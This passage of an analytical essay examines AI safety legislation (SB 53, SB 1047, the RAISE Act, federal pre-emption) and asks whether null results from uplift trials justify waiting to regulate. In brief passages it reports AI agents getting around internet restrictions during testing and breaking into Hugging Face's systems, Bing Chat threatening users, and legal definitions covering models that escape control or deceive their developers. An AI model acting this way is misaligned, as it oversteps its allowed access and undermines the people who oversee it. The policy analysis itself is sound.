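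The enacted law also requires less detail than an earlier draft. In a July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a version that would have made large developers explain how far outsiders could reproduce their risk assessments. The enacted law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results, and the extent of third-party involvement. A developer could probably comply with an account as brief as Meta's of its Llama 3 trial, which omitted the number of teams and the size of any difference.

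### Public information as a legal baseline

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model.

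This exclusion resembles the one in SB 1047, which depended on what an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model, but SB 53 doesn't mention ordinary people. If a dangerous method appeared only in a specialist journal, where a novice would never look, a model that gave the method to a novice could have exposed its developer to liability under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the journal article seems to be enough to exclude the risk.

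In other respects SB 53's exclusion is narrower than SB 1047's. If a method is scattered across 20 papers and a model combines them into one clear set of instructions, the information is arguably no longer available in a similar form. The exclusion also doesn't cover information that people can get only from another AI model, even a small one. SB 1047 ruled out only other *covered* models, so its baseline could have included small ones. SB 53's wording avoids the problem with open-weight releases, where each new model makes the next one look less risky.

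The exclusion makes sense because a developer might otherwise have to assess the danger of a model that repeats a textbook. But it is based on whether information is available, and a model can provide uplift by helping people find and use available information. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models answered more questions correctly, and some of the additional answers were presumably already online. A developer could read SB 53 as letting it ignore that part of the gain, however much the model had helped.

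The exclusion also gives developers a reason to compare models with the web, as Apertus's developers did, instead of running trials with people. SB 53 requires no particular test, so a large frontier developer could do the same. The exclusion matters much less for cyberattacks and loss of control, because those categories depend on what a model does, not on the information it provides.

In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the exclusion among the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns, but did not name anyone who had asked for it. The July draft would instead have had developers explain how, if at all, they left low-risk models out of their safety protocols. The final law covers every model above the size threshold but excludes one kind of risk.

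In the same analysis, the committee quoted the working group's advice on marginal risk and argued that a frontier model goes beyond a search engine because it can combine information and guide the user. The argument is reasonable, and Zhang and colleagues later provided evidence for part of it. The legislature also adopted the idea of a baseline, but its staff's evidence on chatbots and biological weapons was the 2023 MIT classroom exercise, which had no internet-only group for comparison. The committee didn't cite the trials by RAND, OpenAI or Meta, which had one.

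### Who supported SB 53, and on what grounds?

Anthropic was the only frontier developer registered in support of the bill. Other supporters included AI safety groups, labour unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which advocates for children and families. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Association and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless the legislature amended it. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not listed as supporters or opponents. According to the committee, some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

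In its letter of support, Anthropic wrote that it preferred federal rules but that AI progress would not "wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the technical mandates of SB 1047. It also argued that competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes unless the law required every company to have one. Anthropic didn't cite its own recent decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as evidence, although the working group had. Its case for the law was based on companies' incentives, so it would have held even if every model so far had been harmless.

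The Chamber, TechNet and CCIA complained that SB 53 ignored the "very real risks" posed by small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, rather than claiming that the risk was low. They could quote the working group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The $500 million revenue threshold leaves a gap, and the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day need another law.

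But this argument supports a broader law, and the same groups wanted a lighter one. They called a $1 million fine for a paperwork error excessive and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties don't extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. This request matters most for open-weight models because anyone can modify them, but developers who release weights know that people will do so.

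The claim that the evidence was too weak persisted. In July, the committee wrote that unnamed critics of AI safety considered the evidence too limited to justify regulation and feared that early safeguards would hold back innovation. The business groups' September letter didn't claim that the evidence was too weak, perhaps because the working group had just reported the opposite trend.

### New York and the European Union

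New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the committee, the bill defined the relevant risks much as SB 53 did but required incident reports within 72 hours and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The committee's comparison does not mention an exemption for models that resemble ones already judged safe.

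ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes another difference between SB 53 and New York's bill, which then told companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A no-uplift finding would matter more under that rule than under SB 53, because a developer could use it to justify a release to a court. New York amended the act before finalising it in 2026, so this difference applies to the 2025 text. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

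The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to giving a comparison between models legal weight. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the AI Act, and signing it is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter allows lighter treatment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests, and the company must not know of other differences that could foreseeably raise the risk. The company then doesn't have to arrange the independent outside evaluation that the code would otherwise expect.

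This is stricter than the comparisons open-weight developers have used. The company must know the reference model well and have good grounds to consider its risks acceptable, so it isn't enough that a rival has released something similar. Even so, small increases in risk could add up if a company kept replacing its reference model with a slightly more capable one.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

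While California and New York were writing these laws, some in Washington were trying to pre-empt state regulation of AI, meaning override it with federal law. On July 1, 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes that vote and the industry's case for a national standard, which was mainly about cost. Using CCIA's own assumptions, its chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

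CCIA argued that rules are costly, which is the second step of the argument against regulation. It didn't need the first step, that models add little risk, because it was asking for one set of rules instead of many. Its president, Matt Schruers, complained in March 2026 of restrictions "not calibrated for risk", but he didn't cite a test result or say that the risk was small.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) fought each of these moves. EPIC called the White House proposal "heavy on promotion of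 dangerous AI systems", but its main legal argument was that a president or an agency can't cancel state laws, which is equally strong whether or not the models are safe.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise, which they introduced in July as the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and barred states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors were proposing federal duties for the most powerful models, so a claim that those models posed no special risk would have undermined their bill.

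ARI, a group that had called for stronger federal rules in November 2025, argued that SB 53 would be too weak as the national standard. It wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce minimum safety standards for companies. The choice of national standard matters more if states can't add to it, because any weakness in it would then apply everywhere.

### OpenAI's change of position

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the US needed "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the company asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December. OpenAI wanted testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports for the most advanced systems. Stanciuc (2026),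 in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that the request included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", which would require evaluation before a model's release.

OpenAI still wanted federal rules, as it had in 2024, but now said it would support state laws until Congress acted. It also endorsed four California bills. Newsom signed two of them that day, creating a framework for outside evaluation and audits. Another of the four dealt with safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats. OpenAI said it had not endorsed some of these bills before and was reconsidering because of the "recent jump in capabilities". NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them.

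OpenAI was now citing a rise in capability as a reason for regulation, much as the California working group had. But Lehane's main reason was that AI might speed up its own development, and the announcement followed several incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. An uplift trial can't show that a model is safe if the model may cause harm that no person intends, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Even a well-founded null result about biological weapons would not have countered OpenAI's new argument.

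The company also wanted any national framework to apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models and not to restrict open models. These requests could conflict. Under a rule based on capability, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra should face at least the same tests, because nobody can withdraw it after release. OpenAI made much the same point to NTIA in 2024. Its position is easier to defend while open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

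Critics close to the White House said that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise smaller competitors' costs. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to prefer standards they could already meet. But a law that applied only to a handful of the largest developers would put its direct costs on them, so critics would have to explain how it would raise costs for small firms. They could reasonably worry that the threshold would fall later, or that customers would expect small firms to meet the same standard.

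Meta also remained more resistant than OpenAI. A month earlier, Zuckerberg had asked for collaboration with the government instead of a rigid review process. People who think catastrophic risk is unproven had better evidence on one point in 2026 than in 2024, because the trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger than RAND's and tested laboratory work. Neither CCIA's case for pre-emption nor the criticism of OpenAI used the trial.

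### Where matters stood in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

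States kept pressing Congress, and on November 22 the National Governors Association asked for a national framework that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties agreed that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope.

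At a panel in Washington on December 1, Schruers of CCIA, Alan Butler of EPIC and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, agreed that AI needed more oversight but disagreed about who should provide it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers warned that conflicting state rules would burden small businesses most. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

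Fiefia objected to stopping states from acting for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Reassuring test results also go out of date quickly, so his objection applies to them too. If Congress prevented states from responding to new evidence for that long, the federal law would need a way to respond in their place. Trahan had published a summary of her revised bill on November 19 but not the full text.

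## When does a no-uplift finding justify waiting to regulate?

A no-uplift finding is a good reason to wait if the study could have detected an effect worth worrying about, if the models it tested resemble those the rule would cover, and if lawmakers could still act in time if later models did provide meaningful uplift. RAND's and OpenAI's 2024 trials were too small to detect a moderate effect, and they tested an earlier generation of models than SB 1047 was written to cover. But there are other arguments for waiting, and some are strong.

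### The case for waiting

On September 24, 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers, most of them at American universities, published an influential version of the case. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". It used the debate over SB 1047 to show how little researchers and policymakers agreed on what that evidence was. It warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

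Regulating early can reduce innovation as well as add paperwork. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% after courts or lawmakers seemed likely to extend product liability. Regulators can also choose the wrong criterion. President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both single out models by the computing power used to train them, as SB 1047 did, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that there was "no solid evidence" behind the thresholds. A bad statute also stays in force until a legislature has the time and votes to amend it.

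In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that there should be no new rules until people understood the marginal risks of AI. He recalled that many had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". The example shows that predictions of danger can be badly wrong, but forecasters who were wrong about GPT-2 could still be right about a model a thousand times larger.

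Gans, an economist, makes the argument formally. In his model a planner decides how widely to adopt AI over two periods without knowing whether it causes damage, and the planner finds out only if people use it. Let *b* be the benefit of adoption, *d* the damage if there is any, and *δ* the weight on the second period. A planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt AI only if the probability of damage is below *b*/*d*. If the planner learns from use and can reverse course, his payoffs imply that full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of

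$$\frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

(His January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff formula above it implies a plus.) If damage is three times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9, the limit rises from 33% to 49%. Trying the technology is worth a small expected loss because the planner learns from it and can stop.

If the planner can't reverse course, the limit for full adoption falls to 21%, and above it the planner should go more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns as time passes, whether or not people adopt the technology, and find that adoption should start slowly and speed up. An economist's advice to hurry or wait therefore depends heavily on whether society can undo a mistake and whether it has to use a technology widely to learn about it.

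Gans mainly has in mind harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which appear gradually and which officials can respond to. His argument for going ahead is good for those harms. It's much weaker for weapons, because the planner would learn of the damage from an attack, and no one can reverse the release of a model's weights. An uplift trial is a form of what Gans calls "lab learning", finding out about harm without wide adoption, and the possibility of learning that way weakens the case for learning from use.

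### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a demand for evidence can postpone regulation indefinitely. Industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all said that the science was too uncertain to act on. The paper quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". It also asks readers to guess which of three anonymised passages came from the AI debate. The AI passage is from a 2024 letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress, and the other two are from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action.

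The passages sound alike, but by 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing that evidence. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that chatbots helped people build weapons. The resemblance shows that anyone who wants delay can use this argument, so it's worth asking what evidence the person making it would accept as enough to regulate.

Bommasani and colleagues didn't say when a no-uplift finding would justify waiting to regulate. They ended with four milestones, including research on the marginal risk of AI for each type of risk and a blueprint matching conditions in society to policy responses. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" because nobody could tell when researchers had reached them. That seems to me the most damaging criticism of evidence-based AI policy as its supporters presented it in 2024, because a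 policy of waiting needs a stated result that would end the wait.

Casper and colleagues also object that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because developers choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. Some harms are also much harder to study than others, so a policy based on the available evidence will neglect the harms that are hard to study.

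Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, such as releasing them, from process regulation, which sets procedures developers must follow, such as registering a model, assessing its risks or reporting incidents. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it's a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI institute.

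A finding of no meaningful uplift was a fair objection to SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but a poor objection to its incident reporting requirements and whistleblower protections. Most opponents asked Governor Newsom to veto the whole bill.

Process rules impose some burden. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration requirement "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form that a few large companies fill in. It's less plausible for an independent outside risk assessment, which is also on their list, though they reply that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of this work. They also respond to the worry that the information might lead to stricter rules later, saying this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. I find that answer convincing, at least as a reply to anyone who has asked for decisions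 based on evidence.

### Old models and new rules

RAND tested chatbots from the summer of 2023, and SB 1047 would have required outside audits from 2026. Using RAND's result to argue against those audits meant assuming that nothing important would change in about two and a half years. An important change came in less than two years, when Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers made similar announcements in 2025.

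Lawmakers have to draft a bill, pass it and give companies time to comply, so a rule debated this year usually applies to models that nobody has trained yet. A no-uplift finding on today's model is weak evidence about those future models unless there is also a forecast of how quickly models will improve.

Economists who study climate policy face a similar problem. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be the best choice when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is better when learning is slow and a sudden tipping point is close. AI uplift looks more like the second situation, because models change faster than researchers can run large trials like the one by Hong and colleagues.

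The mismatch is a problem for supporters of early rules too, and it supports Anthropic's 2024 argument for leaving the details of tests and safeguards open, as SB 53 largely did. A series of null results would give lawmakers better evidence than a single one. If researchers gave the same well-powered test to four successive generations of models and found no meaningful uplift each time, lawmakers could reasonably forecast none from the fifth.

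### What is a null result worth?

Suppose a legislator thinks there's a 50% chance that a model gives real uplift, and a study then finds no significant effect. Let *p* be the legislator's belief before the study, *w* the study's statistical power and *α* its false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the belief afterwards should be

$$\frac{p(1-w)}{p(1-w)+(1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

With 30% power and a 5% false-positive rate, this is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42%. The study has moved the legislator eight points. It would probably have reported nothing even if the uplift were real, so reporting nothing doesn't reveal much. A stronger study would have been worth more:

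| Power of the study | Belief after a null result | Belief after a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

A weak study provides much stronger evidence when it finds uplift than when it finds none. Several weak null results together provide more evidence than one, and three independent studies with 30% power that all found no uplift would lower the estimated probability of uplift to 29%, but the 2024 studies weren't fully independent.

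The calculation uses only the result "not significant". An estimate with a confidence interval contains more information, so it is better to use one when it is available. RAND published enough to calculate one, but Meta didn't.

Gans applies the same rule to the argument that no harm has happened yet, replacing the study's power with the probability that harm would have appeared by now. A clean record is reassuring only if a real danger would probably have caused an accident already. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before the disaster on its tenth.

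A legislator also has to decide how much risk is enough to act on. Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and cuts the probability of a $100 billion loss by a tenth. It pays for itself if

$$\text{probability of the loss} > \frac{\text{cost of the rule}}{\text{share of the risk removed} \times \text{size of the loss}}$$

which here is $100 million / (0.1 × $100 billion), or 1% a year. A legislator who thought the loss much less likely than not, say a 2% chance in any year, should still vote for the rule.

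The threshold is much lower for a loss on the scale of Covid-19, which the International Monetary Fund estimates cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in output by 2024. The same rule would then pay off at a probability of about one in 14,000 a year, without counting any deaths.

The least certain number is the share of the risk that the rule would remove, assumed here to be a tenth. If the rule removed only a hundredth, perhaps because attackers would use a foreign model instead, the threshold for the $100 billion loss would rise to 10%. If it also cost $1 billion a year, it could never save more than it cost. Andreessen Horowitz was making a claim about this share when it called SB 1047's benefits "essentially nil". Uplift trials measure what a model can do, so they can't confirm or refute a claim about what a rule would achieve.

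Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, have written that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because there are no past data. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust any precise figure. But even without an estimate, a legislator who votes against the rule in the example acts as though the probability were below 1%, or the rule were less effective than supposed.

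Together, the two calculations show that a weak study should rarely change a vote. If all of the risk depends on the uplift being real, the null result from the study with 30% power cuts the legislator's estimate of the annual risk by about 15%. That reverses the decision only if the original estimate was between 1% and about 1.2%. With 80% power the range would be 1% to 2.9%, and with 95% power it would be 1% to 10%. A null result from a large, well-designed study could therefore justify voting no in cases where one from a small study couldn't.

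### The developer's interest in the answer

A developer profits if the public believes its model is safe, so its reassurances are weaker evidence than its warnings. A developer with a safe model will nearly always report low risk, but one with a dangerous model may well do so too, because its trial was too small, it chose a generous baseline, or it didn't publish the trial that went badly.

Suppose, for illustration, that developers of safe models report low risk 95% of the time and developers of dangerous models do so 60% of the time. A reader who initially sees a 50% chance that a model is dangerous should lower that to 39% after a report of low risk and raise it to 89% after a warning. These reporting rates could arise without anyone lying, if some developers of dangerous models miss or omit the danger.

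Casper and colleagues describe a legal incentive that works the same way. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the hazards of their products, because plaintiffs can use the documents in court. A developer creates such a document if it runs a large uplift trial and finds an effect, but probably not if it runs a small one. Unless a law requires the tests, a company that tests carefully takes on a legal risk that less careful competitors avoid.

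Warnings can also be self-serving. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* offers the "cynical interpretation" that industry leaders who stress or overstate the dangers present themselves as the only people able to handle them, and so gain influence over their own regulation. Such hype makes both warnings and reassurances less informative. If developers of *safe* models issued warnings 20% of the time in the example above, a warning would raise the reader's belief only to 67%, and a reassurance would lower it only to 43%.

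A warning's credibility depends partly on what it costs the company. A forecast that some future model may be dangerous costs almost nothing and might attract investors. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was more credible because it added safeguards to a product the company was selling at the time.

People other than developers also have an interest in this debate. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 researchers behind *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had industry positions that the paper didn't disclose, among them a vice president at Meta and a co-founder of Databricks. A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies. Casado was more open about his position, saying at a conference in December 2024 that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should be "a voice" in the debate but not drive it (Fortune, 2024). Organisations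 that raise money to study catastrophic risks have the opposite interest.

A person's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. The argument that early rules may be badly designed is just as good when an investor makes it. A trial result is different because readers have to trust whoever ran the trial about what they can't see, including any unpublished trials.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

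A conditional rule is a middle option between regulating now and waiting. Its duties begin only if a model crosses a stated threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the threshold, or tripwire, is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The paper suggests this might mean a better than 10% chance of success for someone with a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no special expertise. A developer whose model crossed the threshold could offer it only in ways that reliably kept such advice from determined users, and would have to protect the weights from theft. A developer that couldn't do both would have to stop deploying the model, or even storing it.

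People who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule, because its protections start only if the tripwire is crossed. Someone who expects that to happen next year can expect protection then, while someone who expects it never to happen should expect the rule to cost little more than the tests.

The paper also uses a null result very differently from how it was used in the fight over SB 1047. It cites RAND's announcement of its January 2024 findings to support its statement that current models probably fall short of the tripwire, but it still argues for preparing rules, since they concern "AI models that do not exist yet". If RAND was right, the duties wouldn't start at once, and companies and officials would have time to work out the tests. This is a better use of the finding than treating it as a reason to do nothing.

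Bommasani and colleagues proposed something close to this, a blueprint matching specific capabilities to policy responses, and they expected "significantly more powerful and risky" models in the near future. The two camps' written positions in September 2024 were therefore closer than the fight over the bill suggested.

Economic theory gives conditional rules some support. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that knows at least as much as its regulator and doesn't bear all the harm it may cause. They prove that the best policy, judged by its worst case, is a cap on how fast the firm can scale up the technology, with the regulator deciding how quickly to raise the cap as evidence arrives. Of the policies that are best by this standard, it is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later. Going slowly is valuable because scaling up can't be undone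 and evidence of danger may turn up later.

In their model the cap depends only on what the regulator can observe, so it can't respond to a firm's test results if the regulator can't see them. A conditional statute has the same weakness, since a duty that begins when an AI model crosses a threshold has no effect unless somebody measures the model and reports honestly.

The wording of the trigger matters nearly as much. If the duties begin only when a study *shows* that a model gives material uplift, an inconclusive trial leaves the developer exempt, so a developer that wants to avoid the duties will prefer small trials. If the duties begin unless the developer can *rule out* material uplift, an inconclusive trial triggers them, and the developer has a reason to pay for a large one. Anthropic applied the second version to itself with Opus 4. But nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability,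 as the Carnegie Endowment paper concedes, so the rule has to say how much uplift a study must exclude and with what confidence.

The benefit of a rule triggered by a test also depends on how often the test detects dangerous models. If the safeguards would remove a tenth of the risk but the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, the rule removes about 3% of the risk. In the example with the $100 billion loss, the break-even probability would rise from 1% to more than 3% for a rule that cost the same. A conditional rule should cost less in the years before it is triggered, which offsets some of this increase.

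The Carnegie Endowment paper also says that conditional rules suit sudden disasters better than harms that build up from many small incidents. Such rules can put careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignore them, so the paper would allow escape clauses similar to the one OpenAI later adopted. In 2024 the paper said it was too early for governments to prescribe specific thresholds, but suggested that the methods might be ready for regulation in "two or so years", after companies had tried them out and outside auditors had learned to check them.

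Those two years have passed, and measurement is still the weak point. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026) finds that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that there are "no reliable means to confirm whether one has been crossed". It recommends giving governments the power to harmonise, verify and enforce the thresholds.

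## Did the assurances reduce outside scrutiny?

Developers' assurances probably did little to reduce outside scrutiny in 2024, and by late 2026 outsiders were examining frontier developers more closely than they had two years earlier. It is harder to say whether scrutiny would have grown sooner or more if developers had not told the public that the risk was small or under control.

Outside scrutiny could shrink if lawmakers imposed fewer duties to test models or disclose the results, government institutes tested fewer models or tested them less thoroughly, auditors and independent researchers got less access to models and companies, or legislators lost interest. Little of this scrutiny existed in 2024, so the assurances could not have reduced it much. Any large effect would have been to prevent scrutiny that would otherwise have developed.

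Restricting the release of models is also different from scrutinising them. In its 2024 decision on open weights, NTIA advised against restricting releases but recommended more testing, audits and access for researchers. Showing that the decision reduced scrutiny would require evidence that the testing and audits didn't happen.

### Cited, influential or decisive?

A lawmaker may cite a finding, may be influenced by it, or may decide differently because of it. These claims need increasingly strong evidence.

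Documents can show that someone cited a finding, but a citation reveals little about the finding's effect. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, describe how a scholar named Love analyzed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times an agency cited a public comment, the comment led to no change in the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. People can also cite a finding after they have made a decision. In another study that Tran and colleagues describe, only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and party-aligned think tanks were cited by both sides, which suggests that people often look for research that supports a position they already hold.

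Showing that a finding influenced a decision requires evidence of what the decision-maker thought before and after learning of it, such as drafts, emails, testimony or a change of position. Shared wording is weaker evidence. For example, Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 repeated Representative Lofgren's phrase "demonstrable risks to public safety", but that phrase doesn't mention uplift.

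To show that a finding changed the outcome, one has to estimate what would have happened without it. Let $v_1$ be the probability of a veto given that the assurances existed, and $v_0$ the probability if they had not. If the assurances never made a veto *less* likely, the chance that an actual veto depended on them is

$$\frac{v_1 - v_0}{v_1}$$

Suppose the assurances raised the probability of a veto from 70% to 80%. The chance that the veto depended on them is then 10/80, or one in eight. Even if they raised it from 50% to 80%, the chance is only 37.5%. They would have had to more than double the probability of a veto to have probably caused it.

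Applied to the two 2024 decisions, these tests give the following results:

| | Federal decision on open weights | Veto of SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone cite a no-uplift finding? | Yes, but RAND's study and not a developer's | Lofgren did, indirectly; Newsom did not |
| Did anyone cite a developer's promises? | Yes, the report noted developers' safety frameworks but declined to rely on them alone | OpenAI cited its voluntary commitments |
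| Did the assurances influence the decision? | RAND's null result probably did, somewhat | Possibly, through the general claim that evidence was thin |
| Did they change the outcome? | Unlikely, given how much evidence NTIA wanted before any restriction | Unlikely, given Newsom's other objections |

"Unlikely" is a judgement, and private evidence could overturn it. The public documents cannot rule out that developers briefed Newsom's office on their test results, or that lobbyists mentioned null results in meetings that left no record. But developers and their allies rarely cited the test results in those documents, which would be odd if the results were their best argument.

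### What California gave up

Whatever its cause, the veto of SB 1047 clearly meant less outside scrutiny. The bill would have let several groups of outsiders examine a developer's work, and its successor, SB 53, kept only some of these arrangements.

| Who would look | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | An audit every year from 2026 | No audit; developers describe how they use third parties |
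| State officials | Signed compliance statements; incident reports within 72 hours | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| Anyone repeating the tests | Records detailed enough to allow it | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| The public | A safety protocol, with redactions | A safety framework, with redactions; yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 |
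| Employees who report problems | Protected | Protected if their job involves critical safety risks |

SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. It keeps those summaries confidential and exempts both them and the incident reports from the state's public records law. State officials may therefore learn things that outside researchers and voters don't.

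The clearest loss of outside scrutiny was the audit requirement. An earlier version of SB 53 delayed it until 2030, and the final version dropped it. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of audits first among the changes legislators had made to address opponents' concerns. The list also includes cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

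Opponents of audits got them removed in September 2025, after the governor's working group had published its warnings and Anthropic had tightened its safeguards on Claude Opus 4. If their case had depended on the claim that models added little risk, it should have been weaker by then. Their success suggests that the opposition rested mostly on cost, liability and a general dislike of state regulation, and would have been much the same whatever the uplift tests had found.

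Rising evidence of risk may well have made SB 53 possible, and legislators may well have dropped the audit requirement to get any bill passed. The evidence would then explain why the law requires disclosure, but something else would have to explain why it doesn't require audits.

Legislators also narrowed what counts as a critical safety incident, mostly to events that cause actual harm. Stealing a model's weights or losing control of a model now counts only if it leads to death or injury. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody was hurt, so a break-in like that might well fall outside the duty to report. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

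### What became of the monitoring NTIA recommended?

NTIA's case against restricting open weights included something like a promise that the government would build the capacity to monitor for danger and could act later.

The parts that did happen were mostly testing. NTIA had pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which planned to test leading models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still tests models, including Kimi K3 in 2026. The July 2026 estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking is also the kind of measurement NTIA had in mind, although a British government institute published it.

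There is much less public evidence of the thresholds and planned responses that NTIA wanted for each risk. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report, and in February 2025 Casper and colleagues counted the government institute as the only process measure fully adopted in the United States. In August 2026 there was still no reliable way to confirm that a model had crossed a developer's threshold.

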